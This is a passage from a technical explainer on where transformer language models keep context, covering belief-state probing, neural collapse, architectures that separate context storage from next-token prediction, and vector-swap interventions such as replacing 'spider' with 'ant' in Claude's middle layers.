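A two-layer model with two numbers per vector can come very close to this. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the text starts with A and $-1$ if it starts with B. The unembedding gives A a score of 10 times the first number, B a score of $-10$ times the first number, and C a score of 10 times the second.

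| Position | Vector after layer 1 | Layer 2 adds | Vector after layer 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, A or B | $(s, 0)$ | $(-s, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | C |
| Second letter, C | $(0, 0)$ | $(s, 0)$ | $(s, 0)$ | A if $s = 1$, B if $s = -1$ |

Each prediction has a probability above 99.9%. At the first position, the last layer has merged the two texts completely. Layer 2 can erase $s$ there and still pass it to the next position, because its keys and values come from the vectors after layer 1, where $s$ is still present.

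At least one of the first position's vectors below the last layer must differ between the two texts, though. If they all agreed, the second position would receive the same keys and values in both cases. Its own token is also C in both, so the model would make the same prediction for both texts and lose one bit.

Here the stored entries for A and B already differ, so layer 1 could copy that difference straight to the second position without using the middle layers. Middle layers become necessary only when the model computes something partway up the stack and uses the result at a later token. For example, "The spider lifted one" and "The beetle lifted one" might both continue with "of its" before they diverge at "eight" and "six". If the model computes the number of legs by layer 24, it can read that number at later tokens from layer 25 upwards. It could also compute the number again from the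 word "spider".

The last layer doesn't have to merge the texts either. If it kept $s$ at full strength, the first position would end at $(s, 1)$. After A, the letters A and C would then tie, and the probability of C would drop to 50%. But if layer 2 wrote C twice as strongly, giving $(s, 2)$, the probability of C would be above 99.9% again and $s$ would still be readable. Training could produce either a model that merges the texts or one that keeps $s$ and writes C more strongly. A probe would show a complete loss of $s$ in the first model and no loss in the second.

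### Belief states

In most processes, the information that matters for later tokens is richer than a single letter. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe it with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A belief state is the probability distribution over those hidden states given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing token $x$ changes it to

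$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of one third. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing "10", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. The digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", but has only a 25% chance of being 0 following "10". A last layer that keeps only the next-token prediction can therefore represent "01" and "10" the same way, even though their belief states differ.

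Any difference between two belief states may eventually change a prediction. A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token, so it can predict optimally only if that state holds everything about the past that bears on the future. This requirement is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues propose that at each position the information must be present somewhere across the layers, but not necessarily in the last layer.

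They tested this with four-layer transformers that had 64 numbers per vector and were trained only to predict the next token. They knew the correct belief state at each position and fitted a linear regression to predict it from the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression recovered the fractal from the last layer. It still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle.

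The other process, Random-Random-XOR or RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. This time the regression failed on the last layer, as the architectural argument allows, but also on every other layer. The regression recovered the belief states only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

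Joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which could account for some of the improvement. Still, a researcher who probed one layer at a time on RRXOR would see poor scores throughout, rather than a mid-depth peak followed by a decline, and could wrongly conclude that the model had never tracked the process.

Shai and colleagues report that another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly, and its belief states were not linearly represented. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a linear layout, and we know that trained networks develop one only from experiments. Those experiments didn't test whether the networks used the belief states they represented.

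Belief-state geometry can even appear first at the very end of a network. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained transformers with a single layer on versions of Mess3. After attention, the vectors formed a fractal of the wrong shape. The feed-forward network then turned it into one that closely matched the belief states. Attention gets the shape wrong because exact updating multiplies matrices in the order of the tokens, whereas attention can only add up a separate contribution from each token:

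$$\bar r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting belief, $d$ the current position, $T^{|z_s}$ the transition matrix given the token at position $s$, and $T$ the transition matrix when the token is unknown. Each token shifts the belief as if it were the only known token, and older tokens shift it less. The last layer keeps the corrected result because in Mess3 different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions.

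Natural language is much harder to test, since nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore generated text with a known hidden state. Gemma-2-2B produced 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea shifted its vectors at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were ordered in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

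A linear reader of that model's best layer predicted the correct belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma. Readings from layer 12, the last, still showed the ring, though with more noise, as the argument implies, because the active direction changes next-word probabilities. But a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising which words go with which direction, and only the remaining 0.08 from having learned the ring.

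### What Theorem 3 proves

Hu and colleagues define a belief state without referring to hidden states, as any vector from which some function can generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities. Their Theorem 3 states that for some process, there is a perfect next-token predictor whose final vector, the input to the output step, is not a belief state. They prove this with the ACA/BCB example, where the predictor gives A and B the same final vector, so no function of that vector can determine whether the text will end in A or B.

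The theorem shows only that merging such texts is possible, not that trained models do it or that they do it for most processes. It also applies only to the vector that enters the output step, so the layer before could still hold a full belief state.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that an exact merger is very unlikely in a trained transformer. The vectors after A and B would differ slightly, and a sufficiently powerful reader could use the difference, so the final vector would strictly still be a belief state. The two theorems are consistent because training can bring the vectors arbitrarily close together without making them identical. The practical question is again whether a reader of limited power can tell them apart.

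Predicting several tokens at once doesn't guarantee a belief state either, as Theorem 4 shows with the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After D the next two letters match, and after S they differ. A model that predicts each future letter separately gives A and B a 50% chance each in both positions, whichever letter came first, so it can represent D and S identically and still get every probability right.

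A different addition to the training objective does force a belief state into the last layer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small extra network alongside the transformer. This network takes the final vector at one position and the token that follows, and has to predict the final vector at the next position. In Hu and colleagues' example, the final vectors after "AC" and "BC" have to differ because they predict different letters. The extra network receives C in both cases, so it can predict both vectors only if the final vectors after A and B already differ. The general proof repeats this step, working backwards from the end of the text.

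To test the new objective, Teoh and colleagues trained models on short synthetic stories, froze them, and trained linear probes on the last layer's vectors to predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead. The model trained with the new objective did as well on the next token as one trained in the ordinary way, and better on distant tokens. This is good evidence for the architectural argument, because the objective changed while the transformer's design stayed the same. Shai and colleagues cite complementary evidence from earlier work on ordinary language models, in which vectors from an intermediate layer predicted distant tokens best.

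Next-token training doesn't require the last layer to keep a belief state, but it also doesn't require the layer to discard information that the next prediction doesn't need. Teoh and colleagues also trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan, where each token is a turn. The ordinary transformer's top choice was always a legal turn. Its final vectors had an effective rank (roughly the number of directions they spread over) of 160.1, compared with 52.7 for the model with the extra objective. When two routes led to the same junction with the same destination, the ordinary model continued them identically in only 65% of cases, compared with 71% for the other model.

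Some apparent evidence for the theorem has another explanation. Hu and colleagues probed an ordinary transformer on a path-finding task and found that its vectors lacked information about future steps. That transformer had not learned to choose the right path, so it may never have computed that information.

### When the training labels shape the last layer

Image researchers found a related effect earlier. SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2020, trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops with different colours. A small extra network, the projection head, sits between the main network and the loss. The researchers removed the head after training because the vectors entering it were much better for classifying images than the vectors leaving it. The loss rewarded ignoring the alterations, so the head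 could discard colour and orientation, which other tasks need. SimCLR's loss penalised keeping such information, whereas next-token prediction mostly just doesn't reward it. In both cases, the best general-purpose features may lie just before the part of the network that serves the training task.

Image classifiers also provide an extreme case, neural collapse. If a network keeps training after it has learned to classify its training images, the last-layer vectors for all images with the same label converge to a single point. The points for different labels end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. With $K$ equally common labels, the cosine between any two of these points, measured from their common centre, is

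$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that this theory seems to conflict with what language models learn. A long passage rarely appears twice in the training text, so nearly every context comes with a single next token, like an image with a single label. The theory would then predict a last layer organised only by the next token, yet language models clearly learn that some contexts have similar meanings.

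The experiments on this puzzle use a made-up language with two colours and four shapes, which give eight labels. Each of the 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape. For example, the input "768", "dark red", "small circle" has the label "red circle". The networks never see the general categories "red" and "circle" as inputs. Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

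Zhao and colleagues compared the last-layer vectors of every pair of inputs and correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity is the number of shared attributes (0, 1 or 2). In the label pattern, only inputs with the same label are similar. Early in training, at around 30 passes through the data, the vectors followed the semantic pattern, with a correlation close to 1 in some networks. This correlation then fell, while the correlation with the label pattern kept rising over 10,000 passes. These changes were largest in the largest networks. The semantic correlation also rose and fell when the researchers compared only inputs with different labels, so the effect didn't come just from inputs with the same label clustering together.

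A simplified model suggests why meaning comes first. Let $B$ be a table that records which attributes each label has, so that $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that any two labels share. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step changes the vectors in proportion to

$$W\,(I_K + m\,B^\top B)$$

where $W$ is the fixed output matrix, $I_K$ is the identity matrix and $m$ is the number of inputs per label, which is 100 here. The $I_K$ comes from the unique numbers, each of which appears in only one input. Colours and shapes appear in many inputs, so their effects add up and dominate the first step. By the end of training, the lowest loss requires the eight labels to be as far apart as possible, and the shared attributes no longer matter.

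Even without this arrangement, a linear probe could still separate the four red labels from the four blue ones perfectly, because a flat boundary can divide eight points that are all equally far apart into any two groups. Full collapse does remove variation within a label, such as the difference between dark red and light red. A researcher who measured only the similarity between vectors would see colour disappear, even though a trained probe could still find it.

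This transience occurs over training, and the data are synthetic. The networks went through the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models see most of their text only once or a few times. Each example also had only one prediction to make, at its end, so the vectors at that position didn't have to carry information for later predictions. The experiment therefore shows what the prediction task alone does to the last layer, but not how a language model balances that task against storing context for later tokens.

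An appendix repeats the measurements at every layer. The label pattern was generally strongest near the output. In the colour-and-shape language, semantic structure could remain in the earlier and intermediate layers after the last layer had become more label-driven, which looks much like transience over depth. But in two more complicated made-up languages, the upper layers often showed both strong semantic structure and strong label structure.

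## Experiments that separate storing context from predicting the next token

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer is always used for prediction, so we can't determine by probing it whether the previous token is hard to read there because of prediction, depth, or the vector's limited capacity. To address this, researchers in 2026 built language models that store the context in one vector and predict from another. If prediction makes the previous token harder to read, the effect should appear mainly in the vector used for prediction.

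### The two terms of the gradient

Monea and colleagues split the gradient for the model's weights $\theta$ in the same way as the gradient for a single vector. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Let $g_{ij}$ be the gradient that the copy at position $i$ gets from the loss at position $j$. By the chain rule, the full gradient is a sum over all pairs of positions from 1 to $T-1$:

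$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i,\,j} g_{ij}$$

What happens at position $i$ can't affect predictions made before it, so every term with $j < i$ is zero. Separating the terms with $j = i$ from the rest leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i}\Big[\underbrace{g_{ii}}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} g_{ij}}_{\text{state}}\Big]$$

At "uncle" in the spider sentence, the prediction term adjusts the weights to make "says" more likely, while the state term adjusts them to store information that helps predict the words after "says". According to the state-prediction separation hypothesis, the two terms compete when they shape the same vector, so a model that uses a different vector for each should predict better.

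*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) had already measured what happens without the state term. In its "myopic" training, the loss at one position doesn't adjust what earlier positions computed. A loss of $L$ nats means the correct token got a probability of $e^{-L}$ on (geometric) average. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained normally on 64-token passages, had a loss of 3.28 nats (3.8%). Myopic training gave 3.40 nats (3.3%), and a model that couldn't read earlier positions gave 5.33 nats (0.5%). Most of what later positions use from earlier ones is therefore a by-product of predicting the next token, at least in a model this small. The state term mattered more in the larger models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

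In the opposite test, a frozen, ordinary model supplied the vectors for earlier positions, and a second model learned only to predict from them. Its loss was 3.26, so not having to store context lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats.

In one toy experiment, a two-layer transformer's last layer still held a value that the output there didn't depend on. Each position received a random number $x$, and its target was sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The transformer learned to compute $\sin(10x)$ at each position in advance, although that position's own target never depended on it. A probe could still find the value after the second layer, where only the output step reads the vector. The vector had 128 entries and the model had to predict a single number, so there was plenty of room for the unused value to remain.

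### Two streams with the same weights

Monea and colleagues separate storing context from predicting the next token by inserting a placeholder after every token of the text. The model predicts the next text token at the placeholder, and only those predictions count towards the loss. Later positions can always read the keys and values of the text tokens, but can read those of a placeholder only for the next 64 tokens. The model uses the same weights for text tokens and placeholders.

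The separation is incomplete because each placeholder uses the vectors of the text token beside it. Training therefore still shapes those vectors to help predict the next token, but they no longer have to become the prediction themselves.

The placeholders nearly double the computation, which could improve the model by itself, so the experiments include two controls. The double-memory model keeps the keys and values of both streams permanently. The delayed-state model has the same extra step as the separated one, but it stores the context at the placeholder, so one vector again does both jobs. All the models trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their losses, in nats, were:

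| Parameters | Standard | Double memory | Delayed state | Separated | Compute per token, separated vs standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 1.72× |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 1.83× |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 1.92× |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 1.96× |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 1.97× |

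The separated model did best at every size, and its lead over the standard transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068 nats. The part of that lead that came with the extra step, measured by the delayed-state control, grew from 0.021 to 0.048 nats. The part that depends on separating the jobs stayed at about 0.02 nats. Monea and colleagues take the growing lead as a sign that the benefit will keep growing with scale, but this is less convincing when the gain from separation itself did not grow. That gain is about as large as the one Wu and colleagues found with a different method. It is small but probably not noise, since the separated model still led the delayed-state control by 0.015 nats ($p < 0.005$) when the 131-million-parameter models were trained three times each on 10 billion tokens.

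To check that the gradients really separate, they compared the gradient from the loss $k$ tokens ahead with the gradient from the immediate loss, for each kind of position $p$ at step $i$:

$$r(p,k) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_p}\,\ell_{i+k}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_p}\,\ell_i\|}$$

This ratio was higher for the text tokens than in a standard transformer, and lower for the placeholders, at every distance up to 512 tokens. This is partly due to the design, since later positions soon lose access to the placeholders. In a more informative test on the trained models, hiding all stored context older than 64 tokens raised the separated model's loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the delayed-state model's, so the separated model relied more on what it had stored.

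The extra training compute is a serious objection to the design. When each design used its best model size for a given compute budget, the standard transformer's loss was 0.045 nats lower at the smallest budget. The gap shrank as budgets grew, and the separated design overtook the standard transformer at about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The separated models were only 5–10% slower at generating text, because the hardware can process a token and its placeholder together.

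Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, reduced the overhead by having the prediction stream store no keys or values. Their billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, beat a standard one by 0.028 nats. At strictly equal compute it was 0.006 nats worse, but versions that added the prediction stream partway through training were 0.005 to 0.009 nats better. Adding it for only the last quarter of training recovered 71% of the full gain. Perhaps during ordinary training the layers had already learned to store most of what the prediction stream needs, though all the weights kept training after the switch.

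### Separate towers and the previous token

With shared weights, it is hard to tell what each stream computes. Kim therefore gave the two jobs separate weights as well. A state tower reads the text and stores context, and a prediction tower reads the state tower through attention and produces the next token. Nothing flows back. Leaving out a rescaling step, prediction layer $\ell$ gets its keys and values from the state vectors $s_j$ at positions up to its own:

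$$k_j^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)}\, s_j^{(r(\ell))}, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)}\, s_j^{(r(\ell))}$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is the state layer that prediction layer $\ell$ reads. In the Two-tower model, each prediction layer reads the state layer at its own depth, so $r(\ell) = \ell$. In the Sequential model, every prediction layer reads the last state layer.

Kim used these models to trace how a record of the previous token helps with repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned "Lycosa tarantula" and "Lycosa" appears again, the model attends to the earlier position whose vector records that the previous token was "Lycosa", and copies the token there, "tarantula". The separated models divide the recording and the matching fairly cleanly between the two towers. The state tower's most specialised attention heads put 71–89% of their attention on the previous token, against 17–39% in the prediction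 tower, whose heads did more of the matching. Removing the three strongest previous-token heads from the state tower raised the loss on copyable tokens by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, while removing control heads raised it by at most 0.020.

Kim also trained linear probes on every layer of the separated models to predict the previous token. At "jar" in the spider sentence, for example, the correct answer is "this". Each probe chose among the 8,192 most common tokens and "other". The lowest loss possible from the current token alone is about 5.24 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% on the correct answer. Probes on untrained networks did worse, at about 7.1 nats.

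In the ordinary 12-layer transformer, the late rise in the probe's loss from 2.16 to 3.98 nats means that the probability it gave the right token fell from 11.5% at layer 10 to 1.9% at layer 12. At the top of the Sequential state tower, which also has 12 layers, the loss was 2.03, or 13.1%. The table gives the losses at layer 12 for all the 12-layer designs, including the placeholder design, which Kim retrained:

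| Model | What reads the top layer of the stream that stores context | Loss in that stream | Loss in the stream that predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The output step | 3.98 | 3.98 (the same stream) |
| Placeholders, shared weights | Nothing | 2.70 | 4.29 |
| Two-tower | The last prediction layer | 2.93 | 4.35 |
| Sequential | All 12 prediction layers | 2.03 | 4.45 |

The decline occurred in whichever part of the model predicted the next token. In the Sequential prediction tower, for example, the loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while probes for the next token improved. The state streams never predicted the next token well. Probes for it had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats at their top layers, about what the current token alone allows, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 in the prediction streams.

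The placeholder design is the most persuasive because the same weights process both streams. At layer 12, the previous token was hard to read at the placeholders and much easier at the text tokens, so neither depth nor the weights alone can explain the difference. Together, these results are strong evidence that this late loss of decodability comes from having to turn a vector into the next-token prediction.

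The figure of 2.03 overstates the effect of freeing the top layer from prediction, though. Twelve prediction layers read the top of the Sequential state tower, so training encourages keeping the previous token there. The loss was 2.93 when one layer read the top and 2.70 when none did. Freeing the top layer from prediction therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap between 3.98 and 2.03, and the rest may depend on which layers read it. In six-layer towers, the choice of reader made little difference, with a loss of 2.09 for Two-tower and 1.95 for Sequential.

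The state tower also did not hold a much better record than the ordinary transformer had already formed. The ordinary model's layer 10, at 2.16, was nearly as good as the top of the Sequential state tower. Later tokens can attend to layer 10 through the key-value cache, so the information the ordinary model lost at the top was mostly still available to them.

When a stream doesn't have to predict the next token, its later layers become the most useful. When Kim limited the Two-tower model's prediction tower to early state layers, the loss rose 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as when it could read only late ones. In another version, each prediction layer learned its own mixture of state layers. The last state layer was always the largest source, with 35–64% of the total, although the later prediction layers still drew about a third from layers 1 to 9. This suggests that middle layers are the best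 place to find context in ordinary models mainly because the layers above them have to produce the output.

### From the previous token to facts about the world

Kim's probes tested for a word that appears in the text, whereas the model has to supply "arachnid" from its weights. "Arachnid" is also a candidate for the next word, so a model might keep such a fact in its last layers. The probed models were also small. The main comparison used 12-layer models with 92 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables. The pattern held in the largest model Kim probed, which had 327 million, with a loss of 1.98 to 1.99 at the top of the Sequential state tower.

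There is some evidence of a similar shift from representing properties of a world to predicting the next step, but only in a toy world. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers with one or two layers on the steps of a walker that has to reach a fixed point on a grid in a set number of moves. After the first attention step, a linear probe could read the walker's position and the time elapsed, which together are enough to predict the rest of the path. Near the output, the vectors were closer to the probabilities of the next step alone. The experiment didn't separate storing context from predicting the next step, so it shows the same sequence but doesn't test its cause.

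Larger models offer indirect evidence. In *T²MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fed a vector from a deeper layer at one token into an earlier layer at the next token. Looping through a block of middle layers, sometimes only 20% of the network, often worked better than looping through all the layers. They also added such a loop to a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 35.8% for the same model with the same training but no loop. Middle-layer vectors apparently contain something useful for reasoning at later tokens, and it is probably more than the identity of a neighbouring word. But the scores don't show what it is, and part of the gain over the ordinary model may come from the extra computation.

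### Where the lower loss comes from

Separated models predict better than ordinary transformers, but this does not necessarily mean that ordinary transformers throw away valuable knowledge. Kim provides the cleanest comparison, because the ordinary, Two-tower and Sequential models in each row below use the same compute per token and have the same number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables. The placeholder design uses 1.6 to 1.9 times as much compute.

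| Parameters | Ordinary | Two-tower | Sequential | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 million | 3.306 | 3.301 | 3.232 | 3.250 |
| 27.3 million | 3.113 | 3.095 | 3.034 | 3.045 |
| 92 million | 2.865 | 2.838 | 2.801 | 2.797 |
| 327 million | 2.653 | 2.639 | 2.611 | 2.583 |

Sequential beat the ordinary transformer at every size. It has an extra vocabulary table, but replacing that table with a single learned vector barely changed the result. When Kim gave Sequential as much total training compute as the placeholder design, it also beat that design at the two larger sizes, by 0.037 and 0.025 nats. But its lead over the ordinary transformer narrowed from 0.064 nats at 92 million parameters to 0.042 at 327 million. Kim attributes about two-thirds of this narrowing to splitting the layers between two towers and to reading only one state layer. We can't tell from four small models whether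 the lead would hold at the scale of current commercial systems.

Even at these sizes, separating context storage from prediction explains only part of the gain. Kim trained a variant whose six upper layers all read the finished state, as in Sequential, but started from the state's last vector instead of a fresh one, so that vector again had to both store context and begin the prediction. The variant was 0.025 nats worse than Sequential but 0.039 nats better than the ordinary transformer, so letting the upper layers read a finished state seems to have mattered more than starting them from a fresh vector.

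Another variant casts doubt on the idea that the two gradients interfere with each other. Kim blocked the gradient from the prediction back through that starting vector, and the loss rose by another 0.020 nats. If this gradient had mainly been degrading the stored context, blocking it should have helped. But blocking it also keeps training from making the state a good starting point, and each variant had only one training run.

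The gains also don't fit the explanation that records of the previous token were lost. Tokens that a model could copy with the help of such a record made up 19.3% of the text but accounted for only 8–14% of Sequential's improvement over Two-tower. Well over half of the improvement came from tokens that hadn't appeared in the document before. Better prediction didn't always come with better retrieval from the text. After further training on long documents, the 92-million-parameter Sequential model still had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer, but in texts of about 16,000 tokens it found a hidden five-digit number only 36% of the time, compared with 55% for the transformer.

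## Testing whether the model uses what its middle layers hold

Kim had to switch off attention heads as well as train probes to show that models use their record of the previous token. "Arachnid" at layer 24 needs the same kind of test. If the spider model relies on it, replacing "arachnid" with another class during the run should change what the model writes to fit the new class.

### How to change a vector during a run

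In patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the model then answers as though it had read the first prompt, the copied vector carried whatever made the difference. It also carried everything else about the first prompt, so the two prompts should differ as little as possible. Averaging helps too. To change a property from value $a$ to value $b$, the researcher can add the difference between two averages:

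$$h' = h + (\mu_b - \mu_a)$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean vectors over many prompts with each value. Whatever else varies between the prompts mostly cancels out.

Swapping changes the vector along only two directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the J-lens direction $v_s$ of a concept in the vector and the direction $v_t$ of its replacement, and computes

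$$V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two coefficients $c$ that bring the combination of the two directions closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these coefficients, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the swap, normally 1. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both directions does not change.

Suppose "spider" points along $(1, 0, 0)$ and "ant" along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the vector is $(2.3, 0.4, 3)$. The vector is then 2 parts "spider", 0.5 parts "ant" and a component of 3 perpendicular to both. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" gives $(1.7, 1.6, 3)$. The pseudoinverse is needed to find these amounts because the two directions overlap. A simple dot product would have scored "ant" at 1.7 before the swap instead of 0.5, mostly because of that overlap.

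Removal, or ablation, deletes the vector's component along one direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Removing "spider" from the example leaves $(0, 0.4, 3)$. Its dot product with "ant" drops from 1.7 to 0.32, so removing one concept can also weaken concepts with similar directions.

Any large enough change will disturb the output, so each method needs a comparison.

| Method | What else could explain an effect | Control |
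|---|---|---|
| Patching | Other differences between the two prompts | Closely matched prompts or averages; the same patch at other layers |
| Swapping | The direction also contains some of the answer | Swap the answer itself and compare the depths at which each swap works |
| Removal | General damage | Remove random directions, or another concept of the same category, with a change of the same size |

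Another control, clamping, resets part of the vector to its value in the unaltered run. If changing one component has an effect only when a second component is left unclamped, the effect probably passes through the second component.

Swaps and removals can also produce vectors that the model would never form by itself. Doubling the strength of the swap in the example gives $-1$ parts "spider" and 3.5 parts "ant", and it's unclear how a negative amount of "spider" should affect the later layers. Even at normal strength, the swap leaves the rest of the vector consistent with a spider. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises a related problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A J-lens direction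 only approximates the one the model uses. Removing it therefore deletes only part of the concept, and making the intervention stronger to compensate also makes a larger change along the part of the direction that is wrong.

Self-repair also makes a failed removal hard to interpret. If later layers can recompute the spider's class from the word "spider", deleting "arachnid" at layer 24 may not change the output, even though the model would normally have used it. This is one form of the backup that Harding warned about. Removing the concept across a range of layers gives the model fewer chances to rebuild it.

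### The range of layers

Anthropic's researchers intervened mostly on layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They call this range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when a small shared channel broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. They number layers by percentage, so "layer 71" is 71% of the way up the model.

Below layer 38, the J-lens gives mostly noise. From there until the last few layers, the same word tends to stay at the top of the lens across neighbouring tokens, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. In the last few layers, this persistence falls back towards chance, and the lens matches the model's next token much more often.

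That late switch is weaker evidence than it looks, because every lens has to show the next token at the last layer. The researchers also concede that they chose the upper boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition that separates workspace from output content.

The lower boundary has independent support. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, had asked whether content enters the workspace suddenly, as it seems to in the brain, and suggested presenting the model with graded inputs. The researchers then mixed the stored entries for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", in varying proportions. At each layer they measured how far the vector lay along the line from pure country B to pure country A:

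$$\text{share} = \frac{(h - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

In early layers the share changed smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. But the switch stayed equally sharp in later layers, so the experiment doesn't show that anything ends at layer 92.

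Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the workspace's capacity. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 were facets of one idea, and further tests support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were readable at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When a list of animals turned into a list of colours, colour words dominated the lens after the first colour. A concept can therefore drop out of the lens because the text has changed topic, rather than because of the layer's depth.

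### Replacing the spider with an ant

In one of the main experiments, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the answer became "6".

The model answered with the number of legs on an ant, so some later computation must have taken the animal as its input and supplied the number. General damage would not be expected to produce that particular number, and a direction that only pushed the model towards saying "ant" would have produced "ant".

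The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, replacing each step with a random one from the same category. After the swap, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. J-lens directions worked better than logit-lens or tuned-lens directions on all three models, so a failed swap along a logit-lens direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

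The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly and the model would not need to look anything up. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should start working at the same depth. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

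Nanda considers a subtler version. Perhaps the vectors for a country and its capital differ by a fixed "capital city" direction:

$$u_{\text{Paris}} \approx u_{\text{France}} + d_{\text{capital}}$$

A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them, without first identifying France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer within the workspace layers. But when Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried two-step facts on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better throughout. They suspect that the facts Qwen could manage were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. Qwen may still be adding the two parts in parallel, at least for those pairs.

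It works less well when the answer isn't closely related to the intermediate. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." "Fight" was readable before the model had written any of the second line. When it was swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also affected the earlier word "morning", which the model chose to suit the planned rhyme.

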